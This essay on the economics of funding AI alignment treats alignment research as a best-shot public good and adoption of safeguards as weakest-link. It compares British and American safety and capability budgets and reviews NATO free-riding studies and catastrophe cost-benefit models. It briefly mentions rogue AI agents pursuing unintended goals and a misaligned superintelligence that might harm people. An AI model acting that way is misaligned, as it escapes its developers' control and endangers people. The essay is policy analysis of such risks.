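So far a dollar has counted the same whichever country spent it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to some public goods combine differently. Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. If efforts add up, the world gets 16. For a best-shot good, such as a discovery, it gets 9, the largest effort. For a weakest-link good, such as a flood wall that protects only as well as its lowest section, it gets 2, the smallest effort.

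The economist Scott Barrett later used five types of public good. He calls summed effort "aggregate effort" and best shot "single best effort". *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an essay for AI Impacts, applied the five types to superintelligence.

| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Do countries need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort | Knowledge | Yes, if they supply it together | Not normally |
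| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Disease eradication | Sometimes | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough countries join |

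Wulfsohn considers a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. He treats solving the technical problems, including giving a system the right values and keeping control of it, as a single-best-effort good when taken in isolation. Some country often has an interest in providing such a good alone, so he expects that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve these problems if they were not racing each other.

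Wulfsohn is more worried about mutual restraint. A government that built superintelligence might keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies. If others expected this, they might race to build it first and neglect safety. More research money wouldn't make governments restrain themselves, so he looks to treaties and to norms like the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

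His distinction between research and restraint is useful, but whether his optimism about research is justified depends on the cost. Suppose a single project would solve alignment and be worth $100 billion to the world, divided among countries in the same shares as before. If the project cost $20 billion, the country with 26% of the benefit would gain $26 billion and would pay for it alone. If it cost $50 billion, no country would pay, even though the benefit to the world would be twice the cost. If it cost $10 billion, either of the two largest countries would gain by paying for it alone, so each might wait for the other.

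Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be worse for best-shot goods than for goods where efforts add up, and milder for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this by having people contribute one after another. As predicted, participants free-rode most on best-shot goods and least on weakest-link goods. In Varian's model, by contrast, best shot gives the same result as summed effort, because a single player does all the work in either case.

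These findings are compatible with Wulfsohn's example of a country that pays for everything. A best-shot good is reliably funded when one country values it at more than its full cost and can't count on anyone else to fund it. Otherwise, countries have a strong reason to leave the work to others, because one success is enough for everybody.

He also assumes in his essay that governments are in charge, though he noted in 2016 that the technology industry was leading AI development, and it still is. Governments may see less need to do the research themselves if they expect companies to do it.

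### Discovering a method

Discovering an alignment method is close to best shot because the world needs to find it only once. But nobody knows in advance which attempt will work, so several attempts are better than one. If each has a chance p of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 20% with one attempt, 36% with two and 49% with three. Each new attempt helps only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds less than the one before.

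Suppose a success would be worth $10 billion to the world and each attempt costs $400 million.

| Attempt | Added chance of success | Expected value to the world | Expected value to the country with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0% | $2,000m | $520m |
| Second | 16.0% | $1,600m | $416m |
| Third | 12.8% | $1,280m | $333m |
| Eighth | 4.2% | $419m | $109m |
| Ninth | 3.4% | $336m | $87m |

The world should pay for eight attempts, which would give it an 83% chance of success. The country with 26% pays for only two, because a third would cost it more than it could expect to gain. The country with 17% wouldn't pay even for the first, which would be worth only $340 million to it. With two attempts, the world has a 36% chance of success.

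So although one discovery is enough, funding attempts works much like funding research in the earlier examples. Economists call goods of this intermediate kind "better-shot" goods, and Cornes (2007) describes best-shot goods as their extreme case. Alignment research may be even closer to summed effort than the table suggests, since a working method could combine partial results from many projects.

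The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If all eight relied on the same idea, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of success would still be only 20%. A funder gets more from different approaches than from eight versions of one. For example, LawZero's attempt to build an AI system with little agency and the Stanford project on optimisers have little in common, so a setback in one is only weak evidence that the other will fail.

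More funding can make up much of the shortfall in discovery by paying for more, and more varied, attempts. The number of attempts matters more than who pays for them, so one generous country could make up the shortfall for everyone. But funding can't make a hopeless approach work, and a government that funds a successful attempt still has to make sure the researchers publish the results.

### Adopting a method everywhere

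In the worst case, the adoption of alignment methods resembles a weakest-link good, though Wulfsohn doesn't classify it. If one developer releases a system that causes harm across borders, the care taken by all the others may not help.

Free-riding is less tempting here because no country can do another's part. A country that skips a safeguard lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when the survival of the community may depend on each person doing their duty.

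But countries can still settle on too little effort. No country gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so if each expects the others to do nothing, none has a reason to start. In Varian's model, any common level of effort can last, from zero up to the highest level the least interested player would choose. Identical players can reach the best level for the group without outside help, provided each trusts the others to do the same. Moving in turn also helps, because later players can see and match what earlier ones did.

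Adequate protection is harder to reach when countries value it differently. Suppose three countries' benefits, in billions of dollars, are 26, 17 and 2 times the natural logarithm of the lowest level of safeguards among them. Each level costs each country $1 billion. The third country stops at level 2, so the others have no reason to go further, although the best level for the three together is 15.

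In this case, the other two countries could pay the third to go from level 2 to level 15. The change would cost the third country $13 billion and bring it about $4 billion in benefits, so it would agree for a payment of a little over $9 billion. The other two could easily afford this, since they would gain more than $60 billion after paying for their own safeguards. The payment would have to depend on the third country adopting the safeguards. Extra research grants in the other two countries would not raise the lowest level.

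Payments work less well when the obstacle isn't cost. A company that expects to win a market by releasing its system early may want far more than the safeguards cost, and a government in a military race may refuse at any price. The conditions of a payment are also hard to enforce if nobody can check whether a developer is using the method.

Liability law may help where payments don't. Varian finds that for weakest-link goods, making players pay for the harm they cause isn't generally enough. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and penalises only those who fall below it, can support the best level of care and gives everyone a common target. However, no court can impose such a rule on all countries.

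More developers would make the weakest-link problem worse. If players have different costs, adding more of them makes it more likely that one will have very high costs and do very little. Varian concludes that adding players makes a system less reliable when reliability depends on whoever does the least, but more reliable when it depends on everyone's combined effort. The spread of advanced AI to more countries could therefore bring in new funders for alignment research while making it harder to get every developer to use the results.

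Most failures are less extreme than this. A badly aligned chatbot mainly harms the people who use it, so safeguards at the largest companies protect most users even if a small company has none. Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for such intermediate cases. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight.

Suppose three developers have safeguards at levels 2, 8 and 10, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Total protection is the weighted sum, 2 + 4 + 2.5 = 8.5. Raising the least careful developer's safeguards by one level adds 1 to the total, while doing the same for the most careful developer adds only 0.25. A government funding the adoption of safeguards should therefore start with the least careful developer, unless a one-level improvement there costs more than four times as much as it would for the most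 careful one.

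## What governments spend on alignment, on safety and on AI capability

Government budgets are only a partial guide to spending on alignment, because few have a line for it. Public money reaches alignment researchers through grants specifically for alignment, safety institutes that also test models and study misuse, and broad research programmes with labels such as "trustworthy AI".

It helps to report spending on alignment, safety and AI capability separately. Counting only alignment grants leaves out the money spent on people who work on alignment inside safety institutes, while counting everything includes a lot of unrelated work.

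The figures here cover only Britain and the United States. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so worldwide spending is higher.

### Safety spending in Britain

The Alignment Project, which began with £15 million, is the clearest example of a grant programme for alignment alone.

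AISI, the British institute that runs the project, has a much larger budget. The New York Times put the government's backing for the institute at £360 million (about $480 million) without giving a period, but the sum almost certainly covers several years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had about $15 million for the year. That implies roughly £65 million a year for AISI, so £360 million would last five to six years.

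Salaries probably account for a small part of AISI's £65 million budget. It has about 100 employees, and apart from senior leaders they earn at most £145,000 a year. A hundred people on that salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. Even with pensions and leaders' pay added, most of the money must go on other things, presumably computing power, contractors and grants.

In October 2026, days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million to test AI systems, study their capabilities and risks, and develop technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The press release didn't mention alignment, so it is unclear whether the money will pay for more alignment grants.

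HM Treasury also did not say what period the £120 million covers, although it did for some smaller items. If AISI's existing funding continues, £120 million spread over three years would raise its annual funding by £40 million, or about 60%. Over five years, the increase would be nearer 40%.

The government grouped this money with other spending under the heading "AI Security". techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the British technology industry's trade body, put the total at more than £415 million:

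- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for the first phase of a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) to defend against cyberattacks

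Apart from the AISI funding, most of this money pays for AI tools to fight disease and hackers, which the government would have reason to buy even if every AI system were perfectly aligned.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This is closer to alignment, since a rogue agent may be pursuing something its developers never intended. But the unit will deal with failures after they happen, and its findings will help alignment researchers only if it shares them.

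Broad research programmes are harder to classify. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the government's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, or £400 million a year. One of its six priorities is "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI", but UKRI announced no separate sum for it. An equal split would give it about £67 million a year, roughly as much as the whole of AISI gets, but there is no particular reason to expect an equal split.

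Not all of that money would go to safety. UKRI's examples of responsible AI include fellows working in government departments on intellectual property and public trust, as well as on regulation and safety. But some relevant work may fall under other priorities. UKRI names explainable AI as a British strength, and research on explaining a model's decisions can overlap with interpretability. UKRI also funds AI research from the rest of its budget, outside the £1.6 billion.

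A complete British total would also include Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body separate from AISI and UKRI. The programme aims to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave, so it is closer to alignment than most of what UKRI funds.

### Safety spending in the United States

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and the same amount in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. As Transformer explained, CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million. The loan is a weaker commitment than a budget increase because the extra $5 million a year will stop when it runs out, and if CAISI has to repay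 it, some of the money will come out of later budgets.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also does other work on AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reported that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026 and told it to spend at least $55 million of that on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI.

It is unclear how much of the $55 million supports alignment. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding for NIST's AI work and mentioned interpretability alongside innovation, testing, security and evaluation. Interpretability can help researchers check whether a model is aligned, but a standard way to measure a model's accuracy may have little to do with alignment.

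CAISI mainly tests models, although its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The New York Times reported that AISI also keeps much of its research private. Part of both institutes' budgets therefore pays for club goods.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, could matter more to alignment than CAISI does. It received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, but that total covers every field from astronomy to economics and doesn't show how much goes to alignment or AI safety. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, also pays for some work on making AI reliable and secure.

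Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budgets by mid-November 2026. The Senate text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The proposals for NSF were far apart:

| Proposal for fiscal 2027 | NSF budget | Change from fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | About $4 billion | Down nearly 55% |
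| House bill | $7.0 billion | Down 20% |
| Senate bill | $8.8 billion | Almost none |

The House figure and the size of the President's proposed cut come from *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. The Senate figure comes from *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

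If NSF spent half a percent of its budget on alignment research, it would spend $44 million under the Senate bill and $35 million under the House bill. The $9 million difference is almost as large as CAISI's annual appropriation, so a dispute about general science funding could affect alignment research as much as a decision about CAISI.

Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans put total funding for NIST at $1.1 billion. House Appropriations Committee Democrats said the House bill had $725 million for NIST research and measurement, excluding community projects. The two figures cover different things, and neither shows how much would go to CAISI.

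### Public money for AI capability

The Genesis Mission is an American programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The White House announced it in November 2025 without a budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that federal agencies would spend $5 billion on it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will pay for research awards, specialised scientific datasets and research facilities. The Department of Energy leads the programme and has chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

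If the whole sum went to those projects, each would receive an average of about $18 million, more than CAISI has for the year. The actual average will be lower if datasets and facilities take a large part of the money.

The $5 billion may not increase research spending, because it comes out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kovac reported that total federal science funding was set to fall in 2027. The programme moves research money towards AI, possibly away from other subjects. It counts as capability spending because it is meant to make AI more widely used, but much of what it produces may be new materials or medicines rather than more powerful AI.

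The Pentagon has asked for far more. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Congress could refuse the money, which is part of a $350 billion package that the Trump administration hopes to pass through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Their Senate counterparts proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the requested spending into the ordinary defence budget. MeriTalk's examples of the spending they would move include missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, but not AI infrastructure.

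British capability spending is smaller. The October 2026 Budget gave another £140 million to Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies. According to techUK, £60 million of this is for direct investment in companies and £80 million is for a scheme through which public bodies buy research and development. A few days earlier, HM Treasury had put the figure for the buying scheme at £60 million. The government also promised £18 million for an academy to train chip designers.

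Private investment should be counted separately because governments don't control it. techUK cited an estimate by Public First, a research consultancy, that investment in open-source AI research and development in Britain is £694 million a year. That figure excludes proprietary AI, so total private investment must be higher. The £694 million alone is more than ten times what AISI spends in a year.

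### The figures side by side

| Type | Programme | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment grants | Alignment Project | £15m at launch | First round, from 2025 | Alignment research in several countries, partly with private money |
| Safety institute | AISI, existing funding | £360m | Probably five to six years | Testing, research and grants |
| Safety institute | AISI, October 2026 Budget | £120m | Not stated | Testing, research and standards |
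| Safety institute | CAISI appropriation | $10m | Each year, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Mainly model testing and standards |
| Safety institute | CAISI loan | $10m | Two years | Additional funding for CAISI |
| Broad programme | NIST's AI work | At least $55m | Fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement |
| Broad programme | UKRI's AI funding | £1,600m | 2026 to 2030 | AI research, skills and computing, with trustworthy AI as one of six priorities |
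| Capability | Genesis Mission | Over $5,000m | Not stated | AI for scientific research |
| Capability | Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46,000m (request) | Fiscal 2027 | AI infrastructure owned by the government |
| Capability | Sovereign AI, October 2026 Budget | £140m | Not stated | Investment in companies and purchases of research |
| Private | Open-source AI research in Britain | £694m (estimate) | Each year | Open-source research and development |

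### Three comparisons

The October 2026 Budget allows a comparison of one government's new money for AI safety with its new money for AI capability. The result depends heavily on what counts as safety. AISI lists alignment as one of seven research areas, so the last row of the next table is based on a guess that alignment receives a seventh of the institute's new money.

| What counts as safety | New money | For each £1 given to Sovereign AI |
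|---|---|---|
| Everything in techUK's "AI security" list | £415m | £2.96 |
| AISI only | £120m | £0.86 |
| A seventh of AISI's new money, for alignment | £17m | £0.12 |

A minister could therefore claim that the Budget put safety well ahead of support for British AI companies, and a critic that alignment received about an eighth as much as those companies. The 86 pence figure is the most useful of the three because it involves no guesswork and excludes money for disease surveillance. It suggests that the British government gave its safety institute and its AI companies similar priority in this Budget, though it doesn't show how the government divides its whole AI budget.

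The UK government spends roughly £65 million a year on AISI and £400 million a year on UKRI's AI programmes, or about £1 on the institute for every £6 on the programmes. Research is a large part of both budgets. But AISI's budget also covers testing, and UKRI's includes some trustworthy-AI research, so this isn't a ratio of alignment research to capability research.

For the United States, the Genesis Mission is a better comparison than the Pentagon's request because it mainly funds research and agencies have already committed the money. The White House hasn't said how many years the $5 billion covers, so the next table shows figures for both one year and five years.

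| Safety spending | Genesis spending for each $1 of safety, if it lasts one year | If it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's $15m | $333 | $67 |
| NIST's $55m for AI | $91 | $18 |

The American ratio could be between 18 to 1 and 333 to 1, excluding safety research at NSF or DARPA. Even the lowest figure is three times the British ratio of UKRI's programmes to AISI. Some of that difference comes from the choice of programmes, since Genesis pays for scientific research across the federal government. But the figures suggest that safety receives a smaller share of AI spending in the United States than in Britain.

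The Pentagon's request is about 3,000 times CAISI's funding, but this ratio compares a request for buildings and equipment with one year of a small office's running costs. The ratio would fall sharply if Congress refused the request, even if alignment research received no more money. If Congress instead approved the request and doubled CAISI's funding, the ratio would still be about 1,500 to 1.

### What to count

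Data centres cost far more than researchers, so excluding hardware from both sides would show more fairly how governments divide research money. UKRI's plans include up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge. If all of this comes out of its £1.6 billion, about £329 million a year remains, and the ratio to AISI's funding falls from about 6:1 to 5:1. Hardware makes little difference to the British comparison, but it makes up most or all of the Pentagon's request.

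Leaving out all hardware spending could exclude too much, because alignment researchers also need computing power. Congress gave $30 million in fiscal 2026 to a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which lets researchers use computing power, data and models they couldn't afford themselves. A university team could use it to test a new way of detecting deception in a model, but the budget would still record the money as infrastructure.

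Capability budgets can also contain safety work under other names. HM Treasury said Sovereign AI's buying scheme would look for solutions in "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" as well as healthcare. Assurance means checking that a system does what its supplier claims. If a quarter of the scheme's £80 million went to such work, that £20 million would exceed the £17 million guessed above for alignment at AISI. This work might include little alignment research, but leaving it out understates what Britain spends on AI safety.

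The reverse can also happen. An accountant who had to choose one category for the Stanford grant for work on optimisers would probably count it as safety spending because it came from the Alignment Project, even though the work may also improve capability. If Sovereign AI gave the same money to a company, it would count as capability spending. To avoid this problem, someone would have to read the project descriptions and estimate how much of each project was alignment research, and two careful reviewers might disagree about many of the projects.

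Announcements can make spending look larger than it is. The Genesis Mission draws on agencies' existing budgets, and techUK noted that the British package included existing money for quantum technology. The government may also get its £60 million back if the Sovereign AI Fund buys a stake in a company that succeeds, whereas a grant for alignment research normally brings back no money.

Contributions in kind are even harder to value. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory may value these at close to the full price, but providing them could cost the companies much less. Adding the full £200 million to the government's £100 million for the laboratory would make public spending look three times as large as it is.

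### What low spending says about free-riding

These ratios can't show whether alignment spending is below either optimum, partly because money may not be the only constraint. Kratsios told the House committee that the government struggles to recruit people who can test advanced models, because companies pay them far more. The New York Times reported that many AISI employees had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. A shortage of such people would make the returns on extra spending diminish quickly. But Kratsios also thought CAISI would benefit from more resources, which implies that extra money would still be useful.

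In the simplest economic model of free-riding, the country that gains most from alignment research pays for all of it. The American economy is several times the size of the British one, so the model would suggest that the US spends more. Yet the American institute, CAISI, has about a sixth of the funding of its British counterpart, AISI. This isn't a direct test of the model, because safety institutes do much besides alignment research.

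One explanation is that the United States relies on British testing. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had. When the companies fix them, American users benefit from tests that British taxpayers paid for. But American spending would look much the same if Congress thought testing was unimportant or preferred to leave it to companies.

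Congress's response to the extra £120 million for AISI may help to distinguish between these explanations. If American politicians were relying on British spending, they should feel less need to fund CAISI as AISI grows. There is little sign of this so far. AISI was already much larger than CAISI when a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation.

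## Whether the United States would pay for the research alone

The United States probably gains more from alignment research than any other country, yet it spends little on AI safety. Economists have studied whether the largest beneficiary pays for everyone else in military alliances, where the data are much better. A few have also estimated what a country should spend to protect its own citizens from AI. Those estimates help show how far free-riding can explain the low American spending.

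### Privileged groups

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from a public good even after paying its whole cost. Lecture notes from UC San Diego use American sugar growers as an example. A federal programme is worth about $2.5 billion to growers, including those who never lobbied for it. If all growers were the same size, each would get about $200,000 and might leave the lobbying to others. But 17 plantations in Florida produce more than half the sugar, so each gains about $74 million. Any one of them could profitably spend a few million dollars on lobbyists, even if no other grower contributed.

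The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says that a few members of a group may together gain enough from a public good to pay for it for everyone, though each is tempted to leave the cost to the others. So even if alignment research cost too much for the United States to fund alone, it might still be worth funding jointly with a few allies.

### Who paid for NATO

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to NATO. It treated defence as a public good within the alliance, because an army that deterred the Soviet Union protected every member at once.

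In their model, each country decides how much defence to buy after seeing what its allies provide. Free protection works like extra income, which the country spends partly on more safety and partly on other things. So when one ally spends more, the others tend to spend less.

Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis but the same income per person, and buys twice as much defence. Both countries enjoy the same protection, but one more unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, so Big Atlantis pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. The exception is when countries are so frightened that they put everything they save through an ally's protection back into defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941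 and 1944 even as American strength grew.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on the 1964 defence budgets of 14 NATO members, including these seven:

| Country | National output | Share spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $569.0bn | 9.0% |
| West Germany | $88.9bn | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | $79.5bn | 7.0% |
| Italy | $43.6bn | 4.1% |
| Denmark | $7.7bn | 3.3% |
| Portugal | $2.9bn | 7.7% |
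| Luxembourg | $0.5bn | 1.7% |

They ranked the 14 countries by economic output and by the share of it spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean that a larger economy always spent a larger share and 0 would mean no relationship. A correlation this high is unlikely to arise by chance.

But the result depends heavily on which countries are included. Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, spent a great deal for reasons that had little to do with NATO. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73. If only the United States is excluded, it falls to 0.36, which could be chance.

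The United States produced 60% of the members' combined output and paid 71% of their combined defence spending. The other members paid the remaining 29%, although the simplest model predicts that they would pay nothing.

### Later tests

The pattern soon faded. According to *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015), Sandler and Forbes found that the correlation had fallen to 0.10 by 1975. They linked the fall to changes in NATO's strategy and weapons. Nuclear weapons that deter any attack help every ally, but weapons that protect a particular territory mostly help whoever lives there, so each country had more reason to buy its own.

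Plümper and Neumayer object to the original test as well. The United States had interests all over the world and would have spent more than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. They therefore looked at how fast budgets grew between 1956 and 1988. They counted an ally as free-riding if, for example, its budget typically grew by less than 3% in years when American and Soviet budgets both grew by 3%. By this measure nearly all the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the rest. With Portugal excluded, allies closer to the Soviet bloc free-rode less. The test can miss an ally that spent too little from the start and then kept pace.

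Studies of later periods also give little support to the idea that an ally's size determines how much it pays. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no evidence until 2010 that rich allies were bearing poor allies' share of the burden. For 2009 to 2019, Pedersen and Ohrt found that the size of a member's economy did not determine the share it spent on defence. Small allies did free-ride, but less than expected, because some of the benefits of their spending went to them alone.

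The broadest test is Joshua Alley's study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to Poliscidata's summary, the study found little evidence that members with a small share of an alliance's economic output free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021) suggests that security may be only partly a public good, or that allies bargain over who pays.

These findings make the low American spending on AI safety less surprising. Countries seem to pay for defence when it protects them in particular, and being the largest beneficiary isn't enough. The findings also suggest that American funding might not reduce foreign funding. Plümper and Neumayer cite work by Palmer showing that NATO allies raised their defence spending when the United States did, though by less. A growing Soviet threat could have caused both increases, so this is weak evidence that other governments would spend more on alignment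 if the United States did.

### What the safety of Americans would justify

The United States would pay for the research alone out of self-interest only if the benefit to Americans exceeded the whole cost. Shulman and Thornley tested this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* with the methods that American agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. Their main calculation counts only American lives.

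They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85% per decade. Since five billion is more than half the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

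Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including vaccine development, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. To value the lives it would save, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average.

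| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the package over ten years | $400 billion |
| Fall in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's chance of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million |
| Benefit before discounting | $1.27 trillion |
| Benefit after discounting at 7% a year | $646 billion |

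The package passes the test even with these cautious inputs. The two think it would more likely cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If it did, and agencies valued each life at $11.8 million and used a discount rate of 3%, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

On the cautious figures, the United States would receive $646 billion in benefits from a package that costs $400 billion, so it would gain even if it paid alone. This makes the world a privileged group. If the same protection cost $1 trillion, the United States would lose by paying alone, but Shulman and Thornley point out that a coalition could still gain by sharing the cost.

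### The case for AI safety by itself

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, so the result depends mostly on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley estimate only the effect of the whole package. To apply their method to AI alone, we have to assume what the $10 billion would achieve.

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade. Suppose the $10 billion removed one hundredth of that risk, or roughly 0.01 percentage points. The table shows what this would be worth to Americans, and how that value changes if the risk or the research's effectiveness is ten times lower. The standard values are $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

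| Assumptions | Benefit with cautious values | Benefit with standard values |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's risk, of which research removes one hundredth | $68bn | $169bn |
| Risk ten times lower | $6.8bn | $17bn |
| Research a tenth as effective | $6.8bn | $17bn |
| Both | $0.7bn | $1.7bn |

On the starting assumptions, the programme is worth many times its $10 billion cost. If either the risk or the effectiveness is ten times lower, whether it is worth the cost depends on which values the government uses. If both are ten times lower, the programme is worth far less than it costs, although a much smaller one that funded only the best projects might still be worth its cost.

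The second row also applies to a government that is unsure whom to believe. If it thought there was a one in ten chance that Ord was right and otherwise no risk, its expected benefit would be the same as if the risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate.

### Jones's estimate

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, arrived at far larger sums. In this model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes. If the person spends x, the chance of extinction is:

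δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the added safety helps. Jones shows that at this level:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent, effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for risk and 180 years for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

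For his main estimate, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $5.2 trillion a year for the United States. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Best share of GDP |
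|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective research can lower the best level of spending, as in the 80% case, because less money is enough to remove most of the danger.

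Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs, but zero in 33%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is low, spending does little to reduce it, or both. With the other main inputs unchanged, the model's optimal spending is zero if the risk is cut to 0.1%. It is also zero if spending a year's GDP removes only 5% of the removable risk instead of 50%.

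A small research budget could still be worthwhile. In Jones's model, $400 billion of American spending would lower the risk by only about 0.004 percentage points, less than a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum. The first dollar in the model is also only slightly more useful than the next. If a few early projects were unusually productive, they could be worth funding even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

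Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones is cautious about naming an exact figure. His estimate also covers every way of reducing the danger, including defences against people who use AI to make a virus. One percent of American GDP is about $326 billion, enough to fund more than 3,700 institutes with AISI's budget, but there are far too few alignment researchers to staff them.

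### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can question the risk estimates, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has ever happened and nobody can calculate its frequency. Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they concede that the danger may be lower this decade than later. Surveys of AI researchers don't remove the uncertainty. Jones cites one in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly after minor rewording.

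The harm from misalignment is also open to dispute. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would hurt people, without analyzing its incentives to help or harm them. If the superintelligence gained more from cooperating with people than from destroying them, misalignment would be less dangerous than these calculations assume.

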